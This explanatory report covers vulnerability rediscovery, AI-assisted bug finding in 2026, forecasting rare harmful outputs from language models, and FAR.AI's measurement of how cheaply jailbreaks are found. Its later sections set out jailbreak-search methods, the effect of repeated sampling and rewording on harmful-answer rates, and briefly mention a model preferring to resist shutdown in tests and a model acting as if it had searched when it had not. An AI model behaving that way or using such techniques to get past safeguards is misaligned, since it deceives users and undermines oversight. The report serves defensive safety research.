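| 1 | almost 100% | 43% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 27% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0% |

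The measured rediscovery rate would be 6% in both programs. Reporting ten flaws would end the problem in the second program, but in the first it would do practically nothing to stop an attacker who needs only one. The effort there would be better spent on limiting the damage from a break-in.

Security experts have argued for years about whether software flaws are plentiful or scarce. As Ablon and Bogart recount, Schneier took them to be plentiful, while Dan Geer argued in 2014 that they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up. If Geer is right, a government could leave its adversaries with very few flaws by buying and reporting them, but if flaws are plentiful, it would have to keep buying them forever.

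The evidence is mixed on whether the rate of new finds declines over time, and the answer probably varies from one program to another. Rescorla found almost no decline. Ozment did find one in a version of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pride themselves on its security. He estimated that only about 4 flaws remained under one statistical model and about 11 under another. Later work with more data still showed a decline, but it began later and was slower than he had thought. However, many of the exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart said that code with one flaw usually has others, and that many bug hunters start searching a piece of code as soon as someone publishes a flaw in it.

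For a single flaw, the two readings can lead to the same decision. Ablon and Bogart point out that an agency can argue for keeping the flaw under either one, because closing it protects people very little if flaws are plentiful, and an adversary probably won't find it if flaws are hard to find. The two readings give opposite advice about the agency's whole stock. If there are few flaws, each one the agency keeps is a substantial part of the remaining danger to the public, and reporting them all could make the software safe. The agency would lose its tools by reporting them all if there were a vast number, and attackers would hardly be inconvenienced.

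### Whether a government should keep a flaw

In the United States, government agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide jointly whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and police work. After Heartbleed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel published a list of questions for officials to ask, including how likely it was that someone else would discover the flaw. Other questions were how widely people use the software, how much harm an adversary could do, whether the government would notice if someone else exploited the flaw, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before reporting it.

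The rediscovery rate is the one item on the list that outsiders could try to measure, and in 2017 both sides of the debate had an estimate. RAND's 5.76% suggested that keeping flaws might be reasonable. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as the July study found, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. The White House was reviewing the process at the time. Of the 287 serious Android flaws on record in 2016, other people would have independently found about 17 at a rate of 6%, compared with 63 at 21.9%.

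The July version also claimed that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and others had rediscovered. Herr and Schneier (2017) repeated this claim in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The figure came from applying the July rediscovery rates to another researcher's estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) held. Aitel and others objected that data on bug reports could not support it. Herr and colleagues removed the calculation in October, acknowledging that no public research had established what the government's flaws were like. They were right to remove it, because it depended on guesses about how many flaws the NSA held and whether they resembled those in public bug trackers.

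RAND's rate has a similar limitation. A government wants to know how many of its stockpiled flaws a rival government also holds, but Ablon and Bogart could only measure how many the public had found. They describe the assumption that the two rates are similar as weak. Rival agencies' stockpiles may overlap more with each other than with public discoveries, because the agencies use similar methods and want the same kinds of flaw. They may also overlap less, because an agency that already has a few ways into a product has little reason to look for more. Aitel thought a proper answer would require security clearances from the United States, China and Russia.

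The one small piece of direct evidence comes from hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained from the NSA and published in 2016 and 2017. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in someone else's attacks and been patched. That is a rate of 20%, but it is based on only five flaws, and nobody outside the NSA knows how typical they were.

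The same leak showed a risk that the rediscovery rate doesn't measure. WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware around the world in May 2017, exploited one of the NSA's flaws. Its creators didn't need to rediscover the flaw because the Shadow Brokers had published it.

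## The Linux kernel and Samba in 2026: duplicate finds by people using AI

In the largest of the studies from 2005 to 2017, about one in eight serious flaws had a second finder, and none of those finders had a language model. By spring 2026, many people were searching the same open-source code with the same few models, and its maintainers were getting duplicate reports.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud-computing software OpenStack, was facing a flood of reports from people using language models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a public security mailing list on 28 April, Stanley (2026) described being "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, so there was no point in handling them under embargo.

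Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, replied that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026), who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), was seeing duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated in the same thread that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, which lets Linux and Windows computers share files, were reported more than once. The invalid reports had so far each been wrong in a different way. If that pattern holds, a second report of the same flaw is some evidence that the flaw is real.

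These are impressions from busy people, not measured rates. Bagnall gave no count and no period, and nobody has checked the reports by hand, as Herr and colleagues eventually did for Chrome. ROI AI (2026), a vendor posting in the same thread, had sent OpenStack about a dozen flaws, yet Stanley had called none of them a duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's flaws had second finders, the chance of 12 in a row without one would be less than 1%. But Bachmeyer (2026), another participant, pointed out that many projects now throw away AI-generated reports without answering, so silence doesn't show that a report was new. Maintainers of separate projects described duplicates, so it is hard to doubt that they occur, but a third is only a rough figure for one project.

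### Why similar tools find the same flaws

Bachmeyer's explanation was that a language model gives similar results to people who ask it similar questions. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each searcher finds 10 of them at random, a second searcher has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw that the first one found. If everyone uses a tool that can detect only the same 50 flaws, the chance is 20%. With five other searchers, the chance that at least one finds that flaw is about 5% under random search and 67% with the shared tool.

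More people searching can have the same effect, even without a shared tool. About 111 other people searching at random would also produce a 67% chance. In 2026, language models made people's methods more alike and let many more people search. The maintainers' reports don't show how much each change contributed to the duplicates.

Stanley also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a model might reveal a secret flaw to others after a maintainer asked it for help. Colleagues gave Stanley reasons to doubt this. AI companies promise in some business contracts not to do it, and new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days. This kind of leak is therefore probably too slow to explain duplicates that arrive within days, but two people can get similar answers from a model that wasn't trained on what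 either of them typed.

Colleagues also objected that public language models are slow and expensive. They argued that saying someone else could find the flaw with the same model only means that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw. This is a fair objection to the word "trivially", but it doesn't help much when several groups have evidently spent the time and money already.

An embargo's risk depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and those finds came at a steady rate, a one-week embargo would carry only a 3% risk of a second find. The risk in the first week is probably higher than that, because people rush to search when a new model or a new kind of flaw appears.

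When attackers and defenders find many of the same flaws, keeping those flaws secret is less useful and fixing them is more useful. In the example with 50 detectable flaws, an attacker with the shared tool finds 10. If five defenders have each found 10 as well, and the maintainers have fixed them all, about three of the attacker's 10 flaws remain unfixed. Under random search, more than nine would remain.

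### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two sets of Linux flaws, made public within about a week of each other, show how these pressures combine. The first, Copy Fail, appeared at the end of April 2026. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, the security firm Theori had found it with help from its own AI tools, along with other flaws in the same part of the kernel that it was keeping private.

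Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, realised that the fixes for Copy Fail did not go far enough. Kim found two related flaws that together gave the same control, and named them Dirty Frag. The security company Reconix has pieced together the first reports from Kim's write-up and public archives. With the later events added, the sequence was:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the first flaw privately and posts a patch in public |
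| 30 April | Kim does the same for the second flaw; about nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen reports it too |
| 7 May | Kim gives Linux distributors the details under an embargo until 12 May; someone else publishes an exploit the same day, and Kim then publishes everything |
| 8 May | AlmaLinux and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, have patches and mitigations out |

The flaw that Kim and Chen both reported had been in the kernel since January 2017. Nobody is known to have reported it for more than nine years, and then two people did so within nine hours. Chance is a poor explanation for that. Copy Fail had just drawn attention to this part of the kernel, much as earlier discoveries had sent people to graphics libraries in 2004. It is unclear whether Kim or Chen used AI, so the case is good evidence that discoveries come in clusters but weak evidence that AI causes the clusters. (Kim's patch was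 also already public when Chen's report arrived, although Reconix describes that report as independent.)

SiCk, not Chen, ended the embargo by publishing an exploit based on the public fix (*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, 2026). A kernel maintainer had added the fix to a public copy of the code, and Brad Spengler, a well-known kernel security researcher, had pointed out publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, worked out what it was for, and built and published the exploit without knowing that an embargo existed. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," SiCk told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*), adding that no AI was involved in the discovery.

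Kernel developers often fix a flaw publicly while telling only a small group why the fix matters. They rely on outsiders not noticing one important change among thousands. According to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, hundreds and probably thousands of researchers now watch open-source projects for such changes. Language models make this easier, since a script can have a model check every change as it appears.

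In the Dirty Frag case, a defender found and reported the flaws first, and a fix for at least one of them existed before the exploit came out. Users were still exposed on 7 May because Linux distributors had not yet released patches. A developer avoids this problem if it runs its AI model only on its own servers, but still faces it if it publishes an improved open-weight model, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one.

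### Whether to give up embargoes

Stanley saw three reasons for handling more reports in public. Coordinators had so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to stay secret. And the whole community could help with a report that was public from the start, instead of a few overworked specialists.

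Bachmeyer added that secrecy can delay a fix because fewer people are allowed to work on it. The maintainers get a duplicate report if the second finder is an honest researcher, but if it is an attacker, they find out about the attack while they are still keeping the bug secret.

There are also good arguments against early publication. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. This makes it more important that everyone can install the fix at the same time, at least when the worry is opportunistic attackers with little skill. Bagnall suspected that the right policy depends on how people update. Some engineers plan OpenStack upgrades as a full-time job, while the programs on their own workstations update automatically. Early publication does more harm to users of software like OpenStack.

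ROI AI argued that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. After OpenStack made one of ROI AI's serious reports public, ROI AI wrote that it would not have sent the report if it had known this would happen. This is a real drawback of making reports public, since a defender's find doesn't help fix a flaw if the defender doesn't report it.

The two sides came closest to agreeing on what a duplicate means. ROI AI described it as a good sign of which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer agreed that it might be, because a flaw found by two people is probably easy to find, but concluded that maintainers should then drop the embargo and hurry.

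Short embargoes seem better than none. Even if a third of flaws have a second finder, the rest have none that anybody knows of, and publishing those at once could alert attackers to flaws they didn't know about. The case for openness is stronger when a flaw can do little damage. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

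None of this makes repairs faster. The developer Greg Dahlman argued in the same debate that language models have reduced the work of finding and reporting flaws far more than the work of fixing them, and that shorter embargoes don't change that.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimates that the mean time to exploit fell to minus 7 days in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes this to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

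The mean covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it leaves out those that defenders found and fixed and nobody ever attacked. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers usually win. A few extreme cases can also pull the mean down a long way. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days, although the patch came first in nine cases out of ten. Each extra day that vendors take to patch a flaw already under attack also lowers the mean.

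Counts of zero-days give a better idea of scale. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. The total was 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so there is no clear trend. In one 2025 case, attackers were exploiting Oracle's business software by 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch.

Very few flaws become zero-days in this sense. Between the start of 2026 and 9 November, software makers and researchers published 93,450 flaws with a CVE number (an entry in the standard public catalogue), according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Compared with that total, 90 zero-days is about one in 1,000. The total for 2025 may well have been smaller, but even if it was half as large, the share would be about one in 500.

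The comparison somewhat overstates defenders' success. Charrier and colleagues could count only attacks that somebody had detected and disclosed, and they suspect that people who attack browsers have become better at hiding. Many published flaws are also useless to attackers. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers find most flaws first.

The 2025 figures also provide little evidence about AI. Kutscher reports that attackers had begun using language models during break-ins, but that the vast majority of successful ones still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The figures predate the duplicate reports of spring 2026, so they would not show any change in attackers' habits that year.

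### Project Glasswing

If people with the same tool tend to find the same flaws, defenders gain a lot from having the tool first. Anthropic tried to arrange this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company kept the model from the general public and gave it to a group of defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

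By then, Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have similar models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations and expected many other AI developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That would give defenders about 8 to 14 months from the launch.

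For some flaws it may be less. The security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight detected the best-known one. jericho.blog, which reports the test, acknowledges that supplying the relevant code was a shortcut, because most of the work is knowing where to look. But an attacker who reads a published fix also learns where to look.

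Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In August it began running code scans with a later model, Mythos 5, for business customers, who receive the findings but can't use the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a broader programme for vetted security professionals. (A US government directive also suspended access to Mythos 5, along with Claude Fable 5.)

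Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Most of the partners' work is invisible from outside, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source projects that it searches itself. It covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and on 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
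| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the remaining 4,458 reports will be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the total without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Many others presumably describe real flaws that someone else with a good model could find. Anthropic has also confirmed other flaws that it hasn't yet reported, because there aren't enough people to do the work.

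VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called the results a "staggering failure" and put the number of fixes at only 217. According to KIberblick, the lower number counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of progress, but it is still small next to 5,087.

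VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates had jumped from two in September to 1,670 in November, but misread this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the count doesn't measure rediscovery by others. If anything, the jump suggests that Claude models often find the same flaw twice, which fits Bachmeyer's explanation.

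The slow part is now the human work of checking and fixing flaws. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then had a patch, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

Doubtful reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said that hours of checking reduced five "confirmed" findings from Mythos to one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of the 34 later Anthropic reports that curl has published did not describe vulnerabilities.

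Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

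So far, attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, and the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

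## Anthropic's forecasting experiment: predicting rare failures from small tests

Records of software flaws list only the flaws that somebody has already found. AI developers would also like to know about failures that nobody has seen yet, because a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends language models billions a day.

Suppose a developer picks 3,000 queries at random from the kind that users send, takes one answer to each and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^3000, which drops to 5% when f is about 1 in 1,000. So the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a rate just under that would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million queries. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.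 A model that fails once in 10,000 queries has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, published *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how close each query in a small test came to causing a failure, then extrapolated from the closest ones to predict failures across much larger numbers of queries.

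### How the forecast works

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was a failure. The elicitation probability, which is the chance that a query produces a failure, is more informative. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the same query many times and counting failures. If the failure is a specific sentence, they can also calculate its probability exactly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the chance that the model will write it, however small.

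Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 for a chance of one in a million, −1.93 for one in 1,000 and 0.37 for one in two.

Next they take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. With 1,000 queries, the share is 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries above a score ψ, they fit a straight line through the ten points:

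log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores. They have only an informal argument for choosing it, so its main support is how well the forecasts turn out.

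To forecast for n queries, they look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints log n − b here, apparently by mistake.) Converting Q back gives a forecast of exp(−exp(−Q)) for the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

In a made-up test of 1,000 queries, let the worst query have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth-worst 1 in 10,000. A line through just these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, and it gives these forecasts:

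| Number of queries | Q | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test itself) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

If the rest of the queries follow the same line, a developer who took one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have more than a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A million queries from the public would produce about eight failures. An attacker who found the worst query in that million by chance and sent it 50 times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

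The example also shows how much the forecast depends on a few queries. If the worst test query had a chance of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for a million queries would rise from 5.4% to about 15%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still vary with the queries in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

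For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers threw out those that already contained a key part of the answer. They tried the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. For each forecast, they used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent public use. They usually defined success as the model writing one particular harmful sentence, because the probability of that takes little compute to calculate.

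They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The simpler method relies mostly on ordinary queries, whose scores may be of little use in predicting the worst ones.

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error implies that the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little difference in percentage points, but small probabilities matter to a developer expecting billions of queries.

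Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22, while the simpler method hardly improved.

A forecast that is too low gives the developer a false sense of security. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A method that tends to overestimate risk is safer for a defender, although it will sometimes delay a release unnecessarily.

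Predicting one exact sentence is a limited test, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. So the researchers ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When no test query had reached an elicitation probability of 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this three-quarters of the time. A developer would then have known to expect such a query before anyone sent one. However, the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain a key term without being much use to an attacker.

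The method also worked for failures that involve no attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as resisting a shutdown. They made forecasts only when no system prompt in the test had led the model to prefer the bad option. Their estimate of how many other prompts would do so was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They note that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in real work.

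### What a defender gains

A developer who makes such a forecast learns roughly how likely a failure is, but not which query causes it. A search for extreme failures can locate them but, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, gives no estimate of how often they will occur. A forecast is a useful complement to a search, because a developer who finds the forecast worrying can delay the release, add a safeguard classifier or pay for a longer search. The developer could start any of these before the first of the four dates, the day someone finds the failure.

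The forecasts are less useful for deciding how to search. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed budget who could use either a cheap model or a better, more expensive one to write the queries. The forecasts were right about which model would be more productive 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

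Attackers can make forecasts too, but they are at a disadvantage with a closed model because the developer can calculate probabilities directly, while an outsider usually has to estimate them by sending the same query repeatedly. With an open-weight model, both sides can do the calculation.

It may also be possible to build systems whose failures are easier to predict. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method during training, so that tests on a small set of new tasks give a better estimate of an AI agent's worst case.

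The method's most serious limitation is its assumption that future queries resemble the test queries. They did in all these experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool. An attacker who watches how the model responds and changes the next query accordingly draws from a different pool, which gets more dangerous as the attacker learns. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

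Later work suggests the effect could be large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or trying to get past the safeguards. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of the 25 versions. If rewording that isn't meant to get past the safeguards can do this, a forecast based on one set of phrasings gives little protection against someone deliberately looking for more effective ones.

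Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was easier than predicting what new users will do, because they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both groups.

### What happens when someone keeps asking

The forecasts assume that a model that refuses a request once may still comply when asked again. Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. They first collected the single answer each model gives with randomness turned off, then 10,000 answers with randomness turned on.

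| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. A defender who takes one answer per request would miss this difference, while a patient attacker would benefit from it. On a developer's own servers, though, the attacker has to pay for every attempt and risks a ban.

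These percentages depend heavily on the AI model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful one. Olmo's result is well below that, so the judge was probably more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's answers. But judges can be much worse. In a similar experiment in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), people checked answers that two automated judges had flagged, and considered only 14% of one judge's and 79% of the other's to be harmful. The general pattern of growth is therefore more reliable than any single percentage in the table.

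How fast failures accumulate depends on how much the requests differ in elicitation probability. In a mixed set, requests with high elicitation probabilities produce failures much earlier than those with low ones.

According to Biroli, earlier researchers had found that the share of requests for which every attack attempt has failed follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining requests. Biroli measured this share in small open-weight models and found that the fraction removed by each doubling grew from about 7% early on to 75% or more after several hundred attempts. A defender who fitted a power law to the first hundred attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests would withstand thousands.

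Biroli's alternative is a formula with five adjustable numbers that describe how strongly a model resists and how much this varies between requests. Biroli fitted it to 300 answers to each of 100 variants of every request. On two models, it then predicted the share of requests the model would still resist after up to 10,000 variants, with one answer to each, to within a factor of about 1.2. An earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The formula also did well when Biroli replaced the lenient judge with a stricter one. However, the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted. The tests also covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the theory doesn't cover attackers who learn from each attempt.

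Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also looked for a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using these better estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues' technique requires the model's weights, so it gives developers of closed models another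 advantage.

### Forecasts before a release

OpenAI forecasts failure rates before releasing models, but with a different method, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then counts the failures. Unlike the Anthropic experiment, this method uses real queries, but it counts only failures that occur in the sample and does not extrapolate to rarer ones.

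Some of these estimates are public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the company's harassment policy, before counting other safeguards. It called the estimation process experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the full study, which covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts.

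The simulation's results were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but they were no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more accurate mainly when failure rates changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

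The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and calculated that without these the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. So ordinary users' queries apparently changed little enough between releases for the assumption behind such forecasts to hold roughly, though it holds less well over longer periods. OpenAI found that using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of its own recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and that the forecasts were worst where current use differed most from the old conversations.

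OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure any behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately include more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the imbalance. This would still miss failures that depend on a new model ability, because nobody could have asked for it in the old conversations.

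## FAR.AI's test of four models: the price of finding a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards, which forecasts from ordinary queries don't show. The researchers searched for jailbreaks themselves and, in the summer of 2026, tried the same ones on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

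### How the search worked

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tried only 1,500 combinations. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with dangerous answers, and half made the harmful purpose plain. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks.

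Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 requests per model, so the researchers screened the combinations in three rounds:

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passed the third round was a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first round used only eight requests per combination and rejected few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

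### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Spending per find | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) | 0 |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini.

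These totals count any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The detailed results contradict this, because random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

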